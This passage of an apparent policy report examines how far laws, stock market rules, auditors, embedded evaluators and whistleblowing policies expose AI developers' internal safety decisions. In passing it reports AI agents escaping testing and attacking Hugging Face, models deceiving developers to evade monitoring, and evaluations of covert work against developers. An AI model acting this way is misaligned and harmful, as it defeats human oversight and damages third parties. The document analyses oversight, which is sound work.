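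Even the office receives only a summary of what the company assessed. The company doesn't have to say what it then decided or whether anyone disagreed, and SB 53 doesn't give the office the power to inspect files or question staff.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office, normally within 15 days. The same amendments narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause harm, so a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and materially increases catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they caused far less damage than SB 53 treats as catastrophic (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars in losses). So OpenAI's duty to report the attack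 would probably have depended on the clause about deception. From 2027 the office must report on incidents to the Legislature and the governor every year, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so it won't help anyone judge a particular company.

### What the European AI Office can see

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing it is optional. Companies can prove compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had enforcement powers that let it request information, demand access to a model or recall one.

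In one of that chapter's commitments, signatories agree to define responsibilities for severe risks at every level of the organisation, from the board to the operational teams, and to give the people responsible enough resources. The commitment distinguishes between overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance (checking that the other arrangements function). This resembles the separation Fama and Jensen described, because it keeps the people who run a project apart from those who check it.

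Signatories describe this allocation in a framework that they give to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They also send the office a report on each model. The report must justify going ahead and describe how the company made the decision, including whether outsiders contributed. If Tarn had signed the code, its report on T4 would have to give some account of the chief executive's choice. But Tarn would write that account itself and could describe the committee's role without repeating the committee's advice.

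The public gets much less than officials in Brussels do. Signatories publish only summaries of the framework and the model reports, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards. European readers may therefore learn little more about a release decision than Californian readers do.

The AI Act's duties apply when a company places a model on the European market. A model that only the developer's own staff use may fall outside them, at least until it becomes part of a product.

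### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version would have required each large developer to designate senior compliance staff in a safety protocol. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended law instead requires a framework describing thresholds, safeguards and internal governance, much as California's law does.

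That small change matters for decision rights because the original text would have pushed companies to put a senior person in charge of compliance, and few developers' frameworks name a senior risk officer. A company can describe its "internal governance" without putting a senior person in charge. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original sums, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

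Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), enacted in July 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers internal governance and the risks of internal use. They must also send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of their internal-use assessments, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework duty starts a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Act also requires an annual outside audit, which California and New York don't.

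| Instrument | What the public sees | What only the authority sees | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Framework; reasons for material changes; a report with each released model | Summaries of internal-use risk; individual incident reports | Rules, plus the test results behind a release |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary | Fuller framework; model reports that explain the decision to proceed | Rules and, for the AI Office, particular decisions |
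| RAISE Act, New York | Framework | Incident reports | Rules |
| SB 315, Illinois | Framework; a report with each released model; redacted audit report | Summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports | Rules and, from 2028, whether the company followed them |

None of the four requires a company to tell the public about an unresolved dispute. Tarn's customers would have no legal right to know that the appeal over T4 existed.

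### Who could catch a false account?

SB 53 makes it riskier for Tarn to falsely report that its committee had raised no concerns, which weakens one objection to disclosure. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not make one about its compliance with its own framework. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances, but a report Tarn knew to be false would clearly not qualify. The rule would be much harder to apply if Tarn left the committee out of its report, because a prosecutor would have to show that the omission made something else in the report misleading.

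Only the Attorney General can bring a case under these provisions, and he would need the committee's advice to prove this one. An employee might give it to him, since SB 53 protects some staff who report violations to him. The $1 million penalty would do little to deter a large company, since it is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that the framework duty covers. But the state could allege several violations, and executives may care more about a public finding that they misled people.

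California relied on older laws when it sued OpenAI over its testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the case against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute but does not mention SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it kept its experimental tests under strict control, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

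An allegation like this resembles what SB 53's rule on false statements covers. A breach of SB 53 could still become part of the case, because the Unfair Competition Law extends to practices that other statutes make unlawful. The older laws have an advantage for the state because they let Bonta ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, whereas SB 53 provides a civil penalty for breaking a framework or misleading people about it. He seeks penalties of only $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

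No court had ruled on the allegations when California sued. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what happened, including by publishing an independent report.

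Bonta had already served OpenAI with subpoenas. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, relaying a report by CyberScoop, quotes his complaint that the company answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. Pusateri says OpenAI has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If Bonta's description is accurate, even a state official with the power to demand documents couldn't see much of what happened inside the company. SB 53 doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services that power.

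### Auditors

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies Illinois as the first state to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The audits begin on 1 January 2028. According to a brief on the Act by Carahsoft, a technology supplier, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted report and send them to the state.

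At Tarn, an auditor would ask for the file on T4 and compare it with the framework. She would find that a threshold had been crossed with no filter in place and that the framework has no clause allowing a waiver, and she would presumably report a breach. The audit is probably the only procedure in the three American laws that would reveal the override without a leak or a lawsuit. But its value depends on how strict the framework is. If the framework left everything to the chief executive's judgement, the auditor could confirm that the chief executive had used it, and the report would show no breach.

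The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Companies do the same with their financial auditors, and in both cases the auditor may go easy on a client it wants to keep. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem for its own Risk Reports by having the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve the outside reviewers. Illinois could have similarly required someone other than management to approve the auditor.

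Internal auditors are employees who check whether the company follows its own procedures. They work best when they report to the board rather than to the managers they check. SB 53 doesn't require companies to have internal auditors, although a company that has them could describe them under internal governance. The EU code includes internal assurance among the responsibilities that signatories allocate. Internal auditors can see far more than an outsider who visits once a year, but they normally publish nothing, so here they would mainly be useful to the directors. OpenAI's written rules don't require leadership to tell the board about an override, but an internal auditor with access to the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations could tell the directors instead.

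### The promise of embedded evaluators

Both kinds of audit look at compliance after the event. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further by letting independent researchers work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei proposed this on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outside researchers wanted this. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour. Developers used to give outside testers the finished model shortly before its release, too late to catch problems that arose during training or in-house use. The attack on Hugging Face happened at that earlier stage. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitors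 cover every internal use and how staff respond to alarms. A tester who receives only the model can't examine those procedures.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. These commitments go further than SB 53, which requires neither an auditor nor a committee. But the accord has no legal force, so a company that ignored it would face only embarrassment. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders examine and what the public sees.

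### What Anthropic did

Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an odd choice given that Anthropic pays for the work and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Other evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator shouldn't do other significant business with the laboratory it assesses. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things an evaluator needs, including holding no equity in the company. It isn't obvious that a business partner meets the spirit of that requirement.

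On 15 October, Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, that is much closer to the original promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company laptops, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without asking permission. Anthropic can remove only certain material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of a model's architecture.

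METR can also tell readers what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. Other evaluators get less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

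Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison is useful but makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is. A bank can't remove its inspectors, and they work for an authority that can order changes, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Even so, an evaluator who can read internal documents, question staff and publish findings on "safety practices" could find out whether executives had overridden a safety recommendation, and could probably say so in public. No law in force in 2026 gives an American outsider those powers.

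### What OpenAI did

OpenAI announced its version on 16 November, the day California sued. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduces four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a specific task:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are studying whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
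- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training.
- Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

These are serious projects by capable groups, and OpenAI had no legal duty to agree to them, but they give assessors far less than employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale objected that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts it, Apollo must involve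 OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that this work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The criticism that matters most for governance, made by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had wanted to study internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower than METR's proposal. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access that Altman had supposedly already promised. Balesni has an obvious grievance, but the published terms fit his account fairly well.

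Suppose that, in a dispute like Tarn's, an OpenAI evaluator told Apollo that she had advised against using a model internally and that someone above her had overruled her. Under Apollo's terms, it couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it by other means, which would be harder without access to Slack. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. If it refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential to the agreement. Readers might therefore learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but not what it was.

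By late November 2026, Anthropic had largely kept the promise with one evaluator, and OpenAI had replaced it with a set of short pilots. OpenAI presented the pilots as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a lower standard than Altman's pledge, which the pilots may well meet. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would include information on how test results inform decisions to release a model, which none of the first four projects covers.

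## What must a developer listed on the stock market tell its investors?

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must publish a prospectus explaining who controls it and file it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. It priced its shares at $83, and they began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, according to WBUR's *Anthropic begins trading on the Nasdaq* (2026). Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*, citing Reuters, puts the amount raised at $81.31 billion. As a listed company, Anthropic must also report certain events within days, including some disagreements on its board.

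### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Outsiders knew about the Long-Term Benefit Trust well before the listing but couldn't read its terms. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who hold a special class of stock. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, complained that Anthropic hadn't published the details and that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust. Anthropic filed the trust agreement and its proposed charter with the prospectus.

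Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares:

| Share | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| Class T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors; generally nothing else |
| Class F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven co-founders | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of the vote, including the election of the other directors |
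| Class A | The public and other investors | The same general matters, with one vote per share |
| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" |
| Class N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Sharma notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026) that one of those four seats carries additional approval requirements. If someone outside the trust can refuse that approval, the trust can fill only three seats on its own, one short of a majority.

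Shareholders elect the other three directors, but the founders' single Class F share decides the result. Ordinary investors therefore can't elect a director whom the founders oppose. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. This means Dario Amodei, the chief executive, doesn't control the company alone. If the founders can't agree, the share's votes are split in proportion to everyone else's.

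If the trustees believed that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they couldn't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They could replace the directors they had elected, and the new majority could then reverse the decision or find another chief executive, but this would be slow if the release were planned for the following week.

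The board also has a safety and risk committee, which helps oversee the safety and security of models, though, as at OpenAI, oversight alone doesn't amount to a veto. Its members at the time of the filing were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

Because the trust elects the board's majority, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some governance rules. Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominations and corporate governance committee, which would normally consist of independent directors. This gives an executive a say in a process meant partly to keep executives at a distance from the people who supervise them.

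### How the trust or the founders could lose control

Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper that found a weakness in the trust: a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate it. The founders' share has since changed who might do this. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading on the thezvi blog, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Overruling the trust is presumably one of the "limited matters" on which Class E shares vote.

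Employees may be a better check than outside investors. Many joined because they care about safety, and they know more about the models than a pension fund does. But they also own stock, and a dispute with the trust over a delayed launch might well also be about the value of that stock. Their votes protect the trust only as long as enough of them would put its judgement ahead of the founders' judgement and, possibly, ahead of their own savings.

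The founders' share has no expiry date. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which the company takes the share back without paying for it. The trust would keep its right to elect a majority of the board, and Class A shareholders would elect the remaining directors. The board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so shareholders couldn't replace all of their directors at once.

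Anthropic's trust agreement also has to specify who can enforce it against the trustees and the company, because the trust has no beneficiaries who could sue, as an ordinary trust would. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that it is a "purpose trust", managed to achieve a purpose and not for anyone's benefit. The voting trustees, the company and Founder LLC can all enforce the agreement. Sharma reports that outside shareholders can do so only if they hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit.

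Anthropic's outstanding shares are worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal, so a 10% stake would cost about $110 billion, or somewhat less because Class N shares don't vote. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic, but strategic partners mostly hold Class N, so in practice enforcement is up to insiders.

### What the prospectus adds to the safety policy

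Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* names the people who judge whether a model's risks are acceptable. The prospectus and its exhibits explain what the policy doesn't, which is who could remove those people and who could abolish the trust meant to keep the board independent. The company could be sued over errors in these documents.

Anthropic's seven drafts, all now public, also show how the structure changed. A deal lawyer who compared them for The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) found that the first gave control to the trust and included no founders' share. Anthropic added the founders' 50.1% in a later draft. The lawyer attributes several deletions, including that of a boast about the fastest business adoption of any technology in history, to pressure from SEC staff. The SEC doesn't vouch for the accuracy of a prospectus, but its staff do question the wording.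 No California official is required to do that for a safety framework.

The financial figures also help show whether a developer can afford to delay a launch. Sharma suggests that directors ask what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch, because a company that can't afford to wait will find reasons not to. Anthropic could afford such a delay. It had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, or about $17 billion in 90 days if the payments fell evenly over the year. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale, and customers would keep paying for its existing models.

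The longer-term pressure is greater. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, and at that rate its commitments equal about thirteen years of sales. It can meet them only by growing much larger, probably by releasing better models. An outsider couldn't have worked this out from a safety framework.

Investors learn much less about how Anthropic decides on a particular release. The company writes that it decides case by case and may delay, restrict or withhold a model, which could describe a company that often holds models back or one that never has. Sharma also points to a rule in the safety policy that gives the trust more power than its right to request outside reviews. If Anthropic wants to go ahead mainly because other developers' models already create similar risks, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. This gives the trust something close to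 a veto, but only over decisions that rest heavily on that argument. Sharma still wants investors to ask how management, the board and the trust would settle a disagreement, and who makes sure that the approvals come before the release.

On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for as long as safety required. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz found the prospectus more cautious, with Anthropic playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, and treating slowing frontier development as something the whole industry would have to do together. Anthropic does warn investors that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, which protects the company if it pauses but doesn't oblige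 it to pause.

### When a director resigns in protest

The American rule that comes closest to requiring companies to disclose an unresolved governance conflict is Item 5.02 of Form 8-K, the form on which listed companies report important events to the SEC. It applies when a director resigns or refuses to stand again because of a disagreement, known to an executive officer, over the company's "operations, policies or practices". Within four business days, the company must file a brief description of the circumstances it believes led to the departure, along with any letter the director has written about them.

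The company must also show the director its account. If the director sends a letter disputing it, the company must file the letter within two business days. This lets the director, who is best placed to spot a false account, correct it publicly.

Before 2004, a company had to describe the disagreement only if the director put it in writing and asked for publication. Tom Perkins, a Hewlett-Packard director, resigned in 2006 over how the company's chair had handled an investigation into leaks from the board. Hewlett-Packard announced his resignation but not the reason, on the theory that he had disagreed with the chair and not with the company. In a 2007 order under the new rule, the SEC rejected this theory because the dispute concerned how the company handled sensitive information and how its board made decisions. Hewlett-Packard accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.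 The case suggests that the rule can cover a dispute over who has the right to decide something, as well as a dispute over the decision itself.

If the imaginary company Tarn were listed and a director resigned over the release of T4, the public would probably learn of the override within a week. A director who stayed on the board and kept arguing would not trigger a filing, and neither would the chair of the safety committee, who is an employee. When a top executive leaves, Item 5.02 requires the company to disclose only the departure and its date, and a head of safety may not be senior enough for even that to apply. Anthropic's trustees aren't directors, so one could resign in protest without the company having to file anything under this item.

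Most disagreements don't lead to a resignation. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, read the minutes of eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive on only 2.5% of the issues they discussed. Management presented a single option on 99% of the issues, which may partly explain why the boards disagreed so rarely.

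When directors leave, companies usually cite other commitments or give no reason, and seldom report a disagreement. The departures can still be a warning. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2017), in *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?*, found that companies had worse results, restated their earnings more often and were more likely to face a class action for securities fraud after independent directors left unexpectedly. This is consistent with directors leaving because they expect trouble and want to protect their reputations or avoid the extra work. If so, some of them knew things that investors would have liked to know but couldn't learn from the departure notice.

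China requires more disclosure, as its listed companies must publish independent directors' dissenting votes while those directors are still on the board. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) examined votes between 2004 and 2012 and found that directors who dissented later received more outside opportunities and faced a lower risk of regulatory sanctions. Dissent improved governance mainly because shareholders, lenders and regulators reacted to it. Chinese boards differ from American ones, and directors chose when to dissent, so the careers of those who did may not predict what would happen to others. But the study shows that a stock market can function while companies publish disagreements that nobody has resigned over.

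### What happened when companies had to admit weak controls

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires managers to assess each year whether their controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give its own opinion. If managers find a "material weakness", meaning a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss a significant error in the accounts, they must disclose it even if no such error has occurred.

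Under an equivalent rule for AI safety, an auditor could have reported the missing waiver clause in Tarn's framework as a weakness months before T4's release.

Many companies repaired the control weaknesses they disclosed. *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies and Their Remediation on Accrual Quality* (Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues, 2008) compared companies whose auditors confirmed a repair with companies that left the weakness in place. Accounting estimates became more reliable at the companies with confirmed repairs. In a companion study in 2009, the researchers found that a company's cost of equity, the return that shareholders demand, changed by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points after auditors changed their opinion of its controls. Investors seem to have rewarded repairs, which gave managers a reason to make them.

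Getting companies to disclose weaknesses in the first place proved harder. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, examined companies that later had to correct their accounts because of faulty controls. Only a minority had disclosed the faults at the time, and the proportion fell over the years. Their 2015 follow-up with Wu, *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, may explain why. After a correction, companies that had disclosed their weaknesses were more likely to be sued and to replace their managers than those that hadn't. Earlier disclosure makes it hard for managers to claim they didn't know about the problem. A similar rule for AI developers would need to make the consequences of not disclosing a weakness worse than those of disclosing it.

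Complying with Section 404 was expensive for small companies. In an SEC survey published in 2009, companies that needed an auditor's opinion spent an average of about $2.9 million a year on compliance before the SEC simplified the rules in 2007, and $2.3 million afterwards. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared small companies just above and just below the size at which the duty began, and found that Section 404 made their reported earnings more conservative but on balance reduced their market value. Cost is a weak objection for a developer that takes in $17 billion a quarter.

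Newly listed companies don't have to include a section 404 report until their second annual report, so Anthropic's first section 404 report will probably appear in early 2028. It will cover only financial reporting, so releasing a model without the required safeguards would be outside its scope unless the release affected the accounts.

### Material to whom?

Much of what a listed company must disclose depends on whether a fact is *material*. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court defined a material fact as one that a reasonable shareholder would very likely consider important in deciding how to vote. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), it applied the same standard to decisions about buying and selling shares, and held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on its probability and size. But the court also confirmed that a company may stay silent about a material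 fact unless a rule requires disclosure or its silence makes another statement misleading.

A reasonable shareholder weighs what the shareholder could lose, and that amount has a ceiling. Suppose Tarn is worth $100 billion, and that overriding its safety committee creates a one in a thousand chance of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm to the public is

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion.

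Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million,

or 0.1% of the company's value. Many investors would ignore a risk of that size. If the chief executive had accepted the advice and the six-week delay had cost Tarn 3% of its annual revenue, investors would probably have cared far more. A system built around materiality can therefore produce more disclosure about a delay than about the decision to avoid one. The ceiling matters less for a company as valuable as Anthropic, but large companies create another difficulty. An override at Google DeepMind would have to be very serious before it became important to investors in the whole of Google.

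Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company, and its stated public purpose. The company must also report to its shareholders on that purpose at least every two years. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, so someone harmed by a model who owns no shares cannot. At a listed company, a holding worth $2 million is enough to sue, far less than the stake shareholders would need to enforce the trust agreement.

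Harm to outsiders sometimes costs shareholders money. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Activist shareholders had tried for years to raise the subject at annual meetings, but the company resisted. The risk they had identified turned out to be material, but Meta's founder controlled the votes, as Anthropic's founders now do on general shareholder matters.

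## What is published about how an employee's objection reaches the top?

A listed company must explain why a director resigned in protest, but no stock market rule covers an evaluator who thinks a model isn't ready. How far her objection goes up the company depends on her employer's own procedures. OpenAI and Anthropic publish at least part of theirs, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no whistleblowing policy by January 2026.

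A *whistleblowing channel* is for reporting suspected wrongdoing. Someone investigates the report, decides whether it is true and protects the person who made it. A *dissent procedure* is a formal way to record a professional disagreement and require someone to answer it, even if nobody has broken a rule. Some regulators have one, which a specialist can use after losing an argument.

The evaluator at Tarn, the imaginary company, needed a dissent procedure because she was asking for a delay to T4, not accusing anyone of wrongdoing. An investigator looking for misconduct could find that everyone had behaved properly and close the case without asking whether she was right.

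### OpenAI's two routes

The *Raising Concerns Policy* (OpenAI, 2026), revised on 12 January, treats misconduct and "AI safety concerns" differently. Staff can report misconduct to a manager, to several departments, or anonymously through a service called the Integrity Line. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. Investigators collect documents and interview people, and may tell the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious.

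An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that a model or product could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI wants staff to raise it in ordinary discussions at work first. If that doesn't resolve the concern, they can take it to the Compliance team, which consults specialists and may pass it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI sets no deadline for this process, which it says is not a formal investigation.

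Compliance has the fairly narrow job of checking whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and it may stop once it concludes that they are. This works well when a concern is stuck with a middle manager. It would do little for Tarn's evaluator, because the chief executive had already read the committee's advice and had the authority to reject it.

It is also unclear which route a report of an override would take. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its *Preparedness Framework* as an example of an AI safety concern, but counts an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. A report that an executive had knowingly released a model in breach of the framework seems to fit both. Only the misconduct route leads to a formal investigation with target dates.

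The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI employees who want to raise concerns, had reviewed the previous version and sent OpenAI its criticisms. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new version the most comprehensive that any leading developer has published, and finds that it at least partly addresses 8 of the group's 13 recommendations. But the policy still gives employees no way to appeal and no direct path to the Safety and Security Committee if they disagree with an outcome. AIWI also couldn't tell how independent Compliance is from the legal department and the executives. If Compliance decides that a safety concern needs no further attention, the policy doesn't require anyone to tell the directors about it.

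### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic first published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025. It covered suspected breaches of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* and left other misconduct to unpublished internal policies, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if they were about that officer.

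The July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy provides more than one possible recipient for staff reports, including an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. At least one board member must receive any report about the officer's conduct. But Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is a board member, so this rule doesn't guarantee that someone outside management sees the report.

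Anthropic's directors receive more information about reports of possible breaches than OpenAI's policy requires OpenAI to give its directors. Anthropic's directors get quarterly updates on these reports, including those the company couldn't substantiate. This could help them notice a pattern, such as several unsubstantiated reports about the same team. If Anthropic substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public.

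| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern | Anthropic: breach of its safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | A manager, several departments or the Integrity Line | Colleagues and managers first, then Compliance or the Integrity Line | Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive |
| Who looks into it | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations or a security team | Compliance, with specialists; no formal investigation | The company; the policy names no team |
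| When an answer is due | Acknowledgement in 2 business days, update within 30 days | No deadline | No deadline, but the investigation must be prompt |
| Whether the board hears | Audit Committee, in some cases | Safety and Security Committee, if someone escalates the concern | Quarterly, and promptly in serious cases |
| What the public learns | No promise | No promise | Possibly a notice in serious cases |

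Anthropic also has a process that is closer to a dissent procedure. While preparing a Risk Report, it asks staff to point out weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive this feedback before they decide whether the report is adequate and what to do next. They must then send the report, their decision and the feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

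An Anthropic evaluator who doubted a test could expect her criticism to reach the directors, who can replace the chief executive. But nobody has to answer it, and the directors normally see it only after the executives have decided. The policy doesn't specify whether they read her own words or a summary. The process follows the schedule of Risk Reports, so if Anthropic starts using a model internally between two reports, the next report may be the first to review that decision.

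None of the five companies appears to publish a complete dissent procedure. A company could create one mostly by adding two promises to what Anthropic already does. A named person would reply in writing to each signed objection, and the board would see the objection and the reply before a release if there is time.

### The campaign to publish the policies

AIWI and its host, the German support group Whistleblower-Netzwerk, started a campaign called Publish Your Policies in July 2025, and more than 35 signatories joined. The campaign demands that companies first publish their whistleblowing policies and then provide evidence that the policies work (Whistleblower-Netzwerk, 2025). AIWI suggests figures such as how many reports a company receives, how many are anonymous and how often whistleblowers suffer retaliation.

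At the start of the campaign, only OpenAI had published its policy. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said it had one but kept it private because it "only applies to xAI employees". This is a poor reason, since every company's staff policy mainly applies to its own staff. People considering a job at xAI would want to read it, and so would anyone who depends on xAI's employees to report a danger. In a later round, Anthropic also reported having a private policy, a month before it published one (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025).

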